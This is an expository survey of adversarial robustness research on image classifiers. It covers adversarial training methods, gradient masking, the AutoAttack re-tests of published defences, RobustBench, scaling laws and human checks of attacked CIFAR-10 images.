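Certified defences compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss, or an equivalent quantity, which can prove that no permitted change to a given image alters its label. Wong and colleagues did this for a small MNIST network after PGD training. With ε at 0.1, PGD left 97.66% accuracy and an exact calculation proved 96.7%, so PGD had missed few successful attacks. At 0.3, the limit used in training, PGD left 89.90%, and the exact calculation was too large to finish. They could not verify networks for larger images.

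Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove greatly reduces its accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists a certified CIFAR-10 network from 2018 with 27.07% accuracy on clean images and 23.54% under PGD, with pixel changes limited to about 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison. Randomised smoothing, another approach, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which scales to ImageNet but slows down every prediction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give these drawbacks as reasons why practitioners preferred adversarial training, even though it provides no proof of robustness.

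### Cost and cheaper methods

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as one ordinary weight update. Training with seven attack steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

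Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of this work with a "free" method that computes the slopes for both the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass, then uses them to update the weights and the perturbation. It trains on each batch m times in a row, so that the perturbation gets several steps, and makes m times fewer passes through the data to compensate. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the last one. With m set to 8, training took 785 minutes, and the network reached 85.96% accuracy on clean images and 46.33% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for the PGD-trained network.

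Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM and added a random starting point. They also borrowed techniques from fast-training competitions, mainly lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table gives the time to reach about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Original version | With faster training techniques |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 4,966 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
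| Free, m = 8 | 674 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | – | 6.3 minutes |

Replacing PGD with the faster attack cuts training time by less than a factor of three. Most of the remaining speedup comes from the faster training techniques and a different network. FGSM with a random start was less effective than PGD in Wong and colleagues' own results, although they described the two as equally effective. In longer runs with the same techniques, PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, and the best FGSM version reached 46.06% in 12 minutes.

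Their method also depends heavily on its settings. Training with FGSM from the original image gave 0.00% robust accuracy, and a random start raised this to 44.01%. Increasing the step from 8 levels to 10 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16 levels reduced it to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that variety does not explain why a random start helps. They ran PGD training but pushed every perturbation to a corner of the box, so that each pixel value moved by exactly ε, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation smaller on average, and the gradient is more reliable over short distances. To test this, they trained with FGSM with no randomness and a step of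 7 levels instead of 8. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, this reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

A random start therefore only postpones catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the loss when gradients at nearby points differ in direction. It prevented the collapse in their tests. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several later fixes, such as removing the clipping to ε and starting from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. Catastrophic overfitting was still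 a standard test for new fast methods in *SORA* (2026).

### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, which leaves no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added one. They split the errors under attack into two groups: images that the network gets wrong even when unaltered, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between labels that a permitted change pushes them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each group:

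minimise over θ the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max over permitted δ of M(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and M measures the mismatch between two such lists (Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for M too). The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the network's prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was correct, and so pushes the boundary away from the images. PGD finds the maximum as before, but it must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the gradient of the mismatch is zero at the image itself. The second term doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

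The weight 1/λ sets the trade-off. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε at 0.031 and 20-step PGD as the test:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The last increase, from 3 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises robust accuracy by one. On a wide network with the weight at 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Compared with the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same test, its robust accuracy was nearly ten points higher and its clean accuracy about two and a half points lower.

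Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which a trade-off is unavoidable. They divided a line into short stretches of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that gets every point right has an error rate of 100% under attack, because every point is within ε of a stretch with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The permitted change in this example moves a point to a place where the other label is correct, whereas a change of 8/255 hardly ever changes the correct label of a photograph. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a trade-off is unavoidable in recognising photographs.

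### What recipes of 2025 and 2026 keep

The core of the 2017 method has changed little. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same min-max objective, with ε at 8/255 and steps of ε/4, but take ten steps in training instead of seven. They test their additions on top of plain PGD training, TRADES, and MART, which also combines clean and attacked images. Methods that need less computation are also still in use, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses free adversarial training for all its robust networks.

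Newer recipes often replace the fixed label as the training target. In *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a small guide network learns from unaltered images alongside the main network, which learns to give the same output for an attacked image as the guide gives for the original. Liu and colleagues found that a guide that was somewhat less accurate on unaltered images made the main network more robust, so they pull the guide's outputs towards those of the main network. Other recipes use much more training data, or perturb the network's weights as well as the pixels.

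Gonçalves and colleagues add a small module to the network that rescales hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. With plain PGD training, their ResNet-18 had 85.04% accuracy on clean images and 49.12% under 20-step PGD, close to the wide network of 2017. Adding the module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the common test, accuracy rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%.

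## Re-testing published defences with AutoAttack

Many defences, including the module of Gonçalves and colleagues, do much better under PGD than under AutoAttack, and for some the gap is far larger than it was for that module. Several published defences seemed to withstand PGD but turned out to have almost no robustness.

### How a weak defence can withstand PGD

The simplest cause of overestimated robustness is a badly configured attack, with too few steps or the wrong step size. More steps do not always help. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran attacks of 1,000 steps at seven step sizes on networks trained with PGD or TRADES. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the highest value they could reach by other means.

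Gradient masking is a harder problem. A network has masked gradients if its gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to mask gradients by rounding an undefended network's class scores very finely. The labels hardly change, but the rounded scores are flat almost everywhere, so their gradients are zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can still estimate the gradients of the unrounded scores by changing the image a little and measuring how the rounded scores change.

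Masking can also arise by accident, from the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i · ∇ₓz_i (summed over the wrong classes i)

where z_i is the score of class i and p_i its probability. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1, every p_i is close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Take the picture with scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", and multiply all the network's scores by 100. No label changes for any image, but the probability of "dog" falls from about 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store a positive number that small and records it as zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and so is its sign.

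Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. Almost every slope was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

### Nine defences from 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR conference that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

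Some of the seven defences included an operation with no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues attacked these with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally to get the scores but replaces the operation with a smooth function when computing gradients. If the operation cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the replacement can return its input unchanged. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so each gradient reflected only one random draw. The attackers overcame this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. A few defences passed the image through a long optimisation loop, which made the gradients vanish or explode. For these, the attackers searched only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

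These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four fell to 0% accuracy. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in it.

They also listed five symptoms of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
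- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit does not help the attacker.

Many later papers treated the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list misses some cases of gradient masking, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker.

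### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody has to tune for each new defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn with fixed settings, each on the images where all earlier attacks failed. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It differs from ordinary PGD in having momentum and choosing its own step size. Each update has two parts:

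u = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (u − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

The point u is where ordinary PGD would go next. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which keeps it from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are large.

The step size α starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves α if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves α if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left α unchanged, which breaks the endless cycles that PGD can fall into. After each halving, the attack resumes from the best image found so far, so the large early steps explore the permitted range and the smaller later ones search for a higher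 loss near the best image.

The second attack is Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). "Logits" is another name for the class scores. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest score among the wrong classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For scores of 5, 3 and 0, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, so a defender can't flatten the loss by rescaling the outputs. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either, because both parts of the fraction are differences. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is correct and positive when it is wrong.

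AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the original would fix the loss at −1 whenever the target class t ranked third.

The new loss, DLR, contributed more than Auto-PGD's new step-size rule. Across 43 networks, the most consistent version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with DLR. The older margin loss came close, at 49.46%, but did much worse than DLR on a few networks.

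The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than maximising the loss within the limit. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves the image towards that boundary. It uses gradients of the class scores rather than the loss, so a vanishing loss does not stop it.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, using up to 5,000 queries to the network, and keeps those that move the network's scores closer to a misclassification. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks, but masked gradients do not affect it.

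### What the re-test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, all deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. The median drop was about four points. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on defences with random components, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven.

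The defences that failed differed widely in design. Restricting the Hidden Space (Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to keep the hidden activations of different classes apart. Pang and colleagues (2020) replaced cross-entropy with another training loss. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) proposed k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. The table shows each defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack, with pixel changes limited to about 8/255.

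| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Restricting the Hidden Space | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
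| Replaced training loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the PGD-trained network, accuracies under the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other. On the others, one attack may fail almost completely while another succeeds. For the network with the replaced training loss, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under DLR. FAB left the k-Winners-Take-All network at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, but Square Attack did well against it. DLR was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

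The AutoAttack result for PGD training is especially convincing because it almost exactly matches the result from MultiTargeted, an attack that is not part of AutoAttack. Many defences presented as improvements on PGD training did not improve on it. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, seven had a reported robust accuracy above PGD training's 47.04% but scored below its 44.04% under AutoAttack. One of them fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

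### RobustBench and its rules

AutoAttack became the entry test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) requires each entry to have a public paper, whose authors must normally share the trained network so that the organisers can run the test themselves.

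The rules also exclude three types of network that make standard attacks fail without necessarily being robust: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that can give different answers for the same image, and those that run an optimisation loop while classifying. There is also a practical reason to exclude randomness. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomised defence that misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the network got it wrong.

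These rules don't catch everything. k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic and has non-zero gradients, but a tiny change to the image alters which activations survive, and the loss jumps. Each gradient is therefore correct only very close to the image. Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and RobustBench has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved.

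### Attacks fitted to one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *MeanSparse* (2024) shows why even a network that passes AutoAttack may need to be tested with one. The defence adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. If a hidden activation is close to its average over the training images, the operation replaces it with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker might exploit, and it also makes the operation's slope zero in that range.

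The best MeanSparse network on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which bypasses the flat range when computing gradients, lowers this to 73.10%. Without the MeanSparse operation, the same network scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain disappears. A second MeanSparse network falls from 72.08% to 68.94%. The leaderboard does not flag either AutoAttack result as unreliable, because Square Attack had not exposed the problem.

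Tramèr and colleagues made the broadest study of adaptive attacks. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had already faced adaptive attacks by their own authors. The new attacks were usually simpler than those earlier ones. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two components it depended on and chose a loss that rises only when the attack is getting closer to success.

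The attack on k-Winners-Take-All estimated the slope at each step from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps that the defence introduces. A ResNet-18 that combined the defence with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 50.0%, and this attack reduced it to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defence made the network weaker, probably because the attack used in its training was too weak, as in FGSM training.

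Another of the thirteen defences, The Odds are Odd, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and rejecting it if the class scores change in an unusual way. The test works on standard attacks because their images tend to lie very close to a boundary between labels or to produce abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's scores match those of the ordinary one. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images, compared with a claimed 71.4%. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none. AutoAttack could not have revealed this weakness, because it tries only to change the label and ignores any detector.

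Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language-model agents to break defences on their own. Their strongest agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These models date from early 2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

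### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the standard attacks more precise and reduced the computation they need. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace much of the failure of cross-entropy to rounding errors in the computed gradient. They divide the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the loss. In the example with scores of 500, 300 and 0, the gap is 200 and the scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 0, which a computer can handle easily. They then multiply the scores by a factor, recalculated at every step, to minimise the rounding error relative to the gradient.

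Attacks using ordinary cross-entropy left the neural level sets network with 79.12% accuracy, while attacks using the new loss left it with 40.12%. On one strong CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps with the new loss left 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for a set of attacks that used at least 4,900 steps. The loss does not replace the full set, however, because better arithmetic can't help where an accurate gradient still points the wrong way. On another network, it left 47.05%, while the lowest known accuracy under attack was 39.76%.

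Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single limit because a network that leads at 8/255 may fall behind at a larger one. They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every limit. They used 17 networks to choose the best combination of attacks, then tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 passes through the network per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 under the L-infinity norm. The differences were less than one point on a scale where 100 is the best result from their whole pool of attacks, so AutoAttack remains a strong test for this norm. The choice of limit affected the rankings more, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places as it varied.

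Automated screening is meant to detect gradient masking before anyone runs a full attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with a check on whether an attack has reached a peak of the loss, and reports that 92% of the cases flagged for masking were genuine. That figure does not show how many cases the check missed. Talluri also summarises two findings from 2025 that cast doubt on more defences. TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings, and defences that use an image generator to clean up pictures lose most of their apparent robustness once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and takes enough random samples.

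Not every new defence is tested this way. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) cite the large drops in accuracy that Croce and Hein found, but test their method only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They report about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.20. The true figure could be considerably lower, because all three attacks rely on gradients, and Square Attack, which does not, was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST networks in the 2020 re-test.

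## How far more data and computing have raised robust accuracy

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 44% to about 74% under AutoAttack. The method is still adversarial training, but with larger networks and far more images. Most of the results in the table come from RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard, which does not list the 2025 network.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
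|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (PGD training) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
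| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A WideResNet is a residual network with widened layers, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and processes each patch using information from all the others.

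### What produced the rise

Successive rows of the table usually differ in several ways, but other leaderboard entries allow closer comparisons. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has four entries that each used a million generated images. Robust accuracy was 56.66% for ResNet-18, 60.73% for WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for WideResNet-70-16. The still deeper WideResNet-106-16 added only 0.38 points.

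Added images made a larger difference. WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10's photographs alone, 64.20% with a million generated images added and 66.10% with 100 million. The generated images came from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures resembling their training images. These models learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so RobustBench does not count their output as extra data.

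The quality of the generated images also matters. In 2023, the same network reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million images from a better generator, half as many as it had in 2021. WideResNet-28-10 improved from 63.38% with 100 million of the older images to 67.31% with 20 million of the newer ones.

Weight averaging also raises robust accuracy, with less added computing. During training, the program keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after each update. This copy changes more smoothly and becomes the final network. Two otherwise similar entries on RobustBench suggest a gain of about one percentage point, from 61.56% to 62.54%.

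Better training alone can also raise a small network's robust accuracy considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, six points above the much larger network of 2017. The paper used a fast training method with a safeguard against the sudden collapse that affects FGSM training. In the paper's comparison, only PGD training with weight averaging did better, and it took several times as much computation.

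### Robust overfitting

The wide network of 2017 did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Part of such a gap comes from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, show this in a TRADES run on CIFAR-10, where the error rate on attacked test images began to rise after epoch 105 while the error rate on unaltered ones was still falling.

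One conjecture is that the network becomes so good at fitting its training images that the attack does not remain effective, and the network then memorises fragile patterns that work near those images but don't carry over to others. A simple remedy is to stop training early, using held-out images to choose when.

Wu, Guo and colleagues say that adding data does not easily cure robust overfitting. But in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of generated images in training and found that a very large number of them clearly helps. The table gives their results for ViT-B/2, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, under 40-step PGD.

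| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Each run lasted 1,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 50 million images in total, counting repeats. Training without generated images used every photograph 1,000 times, while training only on generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million, used each one about once. The amount of training was the same, so the gain of 17 points in both columns came from variety. A network that rarely trains on the same image twice has little chance to memorise the area around each one.

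With that much variety, longer training kept raising robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues did not stop training early and tested the last saved version of each network. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far this approach could go by fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources used to train it. Researchers had already used such formulas to plan the training of large language models.

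They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Nearly every image appeared only once. Three generators, run with different numbers of steps, produced images at seven levels of quality. Quality was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. The FID scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, and lower is better.

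Their main formula has three parts:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Better images lower B and E, so they made both depend on the FID. The fitted formula also predicted the losses on two sets of generated images that they had left out of the fit.

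Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of images, so a fixed amount of computing can go toward a larger network or more images. It is best to increase both at about the same rate when the images are good, but with the worst images, additional computing is better used on a larger network.

By this standard, the leading network of 2023 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then trained WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, with one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images, drawing the latter from a set of 300 million. This network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy and took more than 10²¹ operations to train.

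The formula predicts that further gains will be slow and that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and generated images of perfect quality (an FID of zero). Bartoldson and colleagues take this level to be human performance and estimate that reaching it would need about 10³⁰ operations. That is about a billion times as much computing as their best network used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

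The 10³⁰ figure extrapolates nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and assumes better images than any generator had produced. A second formula with a different shape gave a similar value for E (0.52 instead of 0.48), which makes the plateau somewhat more believable. But both fits used one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better design or algorithm could change the constants. The figure is best read as the computing needed to continue with the 2024 method, an impractical amount.

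Generated images also improve certified defences. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change, reports gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy. It also cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

### The highest figures so far

In April 2026, the 73.71% network still led RobustBench, and *Lipschitz Thinking* still called it the state of the art in October. The ViT-L/2 of Wu, Song and colleagues scores higher, with 74.97% robust accuracy (74.94% in a more detailed table in their paper) and 95.76% clean accuracy. Its training used about as many image showings, counting repeats, as the 2024 network's, but only a sixth as many different generated images, of slightly lower quality. Its design therefore probably accounts for the difference. A scaling law fitted to WideResNets could not predict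 this improvement, although the gain closes little of the gap to 90%.

Much higher robust accuracies usually come from testing against a weaker attacker. Wu, Guo and colleagues report up to 93.8% under AutoAttack, but they generated the attacks on a publicly available network without the module they added to it. They acknowledge that an attacker who has the module reduces the robustness to that of the original network.

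### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The pixel limit is supposed to guarantee that an attacked image still matches its label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the unaltered versions.

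On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered images. If they had classified all 7,371 remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of another class. The others showed nothing recognisable.

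An attack on an ordinary network rarely changes what people see in an image, because the network reacts to patterns that people hardly notice. A robust network relies more on what people see, so an attacker has to change the visible content to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that images made to attack a robust network fool people more easily. The test therefore becomes less fair as networks become more robust.

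Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite error, in which a network keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. They made small changes to images of handwritten digits so that human labellers saw a different digit, but robust networks still gave the original answer. Some of those networks were proven to keep the same output under any change of that size. On such images the proof guarantees a wrong answer, which the standard test counts as correct.

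These results suggest that 100% is the wrong target for robust accuracy at 8/255. A network that saw exactly as people do would be marked wrong for correctly reporting that an attacked image no longer shows a horse. Without the 727 invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. But the attack would produce different images against a different network, so people would have to check again which ones are invalid. The pixel limit was meant to make such human judgement unnecessary.

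The exact percentages are less certain than the basic finding. All three participants belonged to the research team. They saw the unaltered images after the attacked ones and may have remembered them, but they still got more than a tenth wrong. Some of their errors on attacked images therefore come from the photographs being tiny and unclear rather than from the attack. The estimate of human accuracy also assumes that people would get the other 7,371 images right, which pushes it upwards.

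Bartoldson and colleagues point out that human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau. This may be partly a coincidence, because the people saw images made to fool a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, while the plateau is predicted for attacks on a far better, hypothetical network. Attacks on that network might well produce more invalid images.

### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares the 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinarily trained networks. No robust network is as accurate on unaltered images as the best ordinary network for its dataset. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary network classifies 99.50% of these images correctly and the robust WideResNet-94-16 classifies 93.68% correctly, so the robust network makes more than twelve times as many errors.

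Part of that difference comes from better network designs. The table shows how much lower clean accuracy is for robust networks than for ordinary networks of the same design, where published figures exist.

| Dataset and limit | Networks compared | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 0.8 to 7.0 |
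| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | gain of 0.4 to loss of 20.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. These comparisons probably understate how much accuracy recent networks lose through adversarial training, because the ordinary ImageNet networks used older training recipes and many of the best robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on millions of generated images that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

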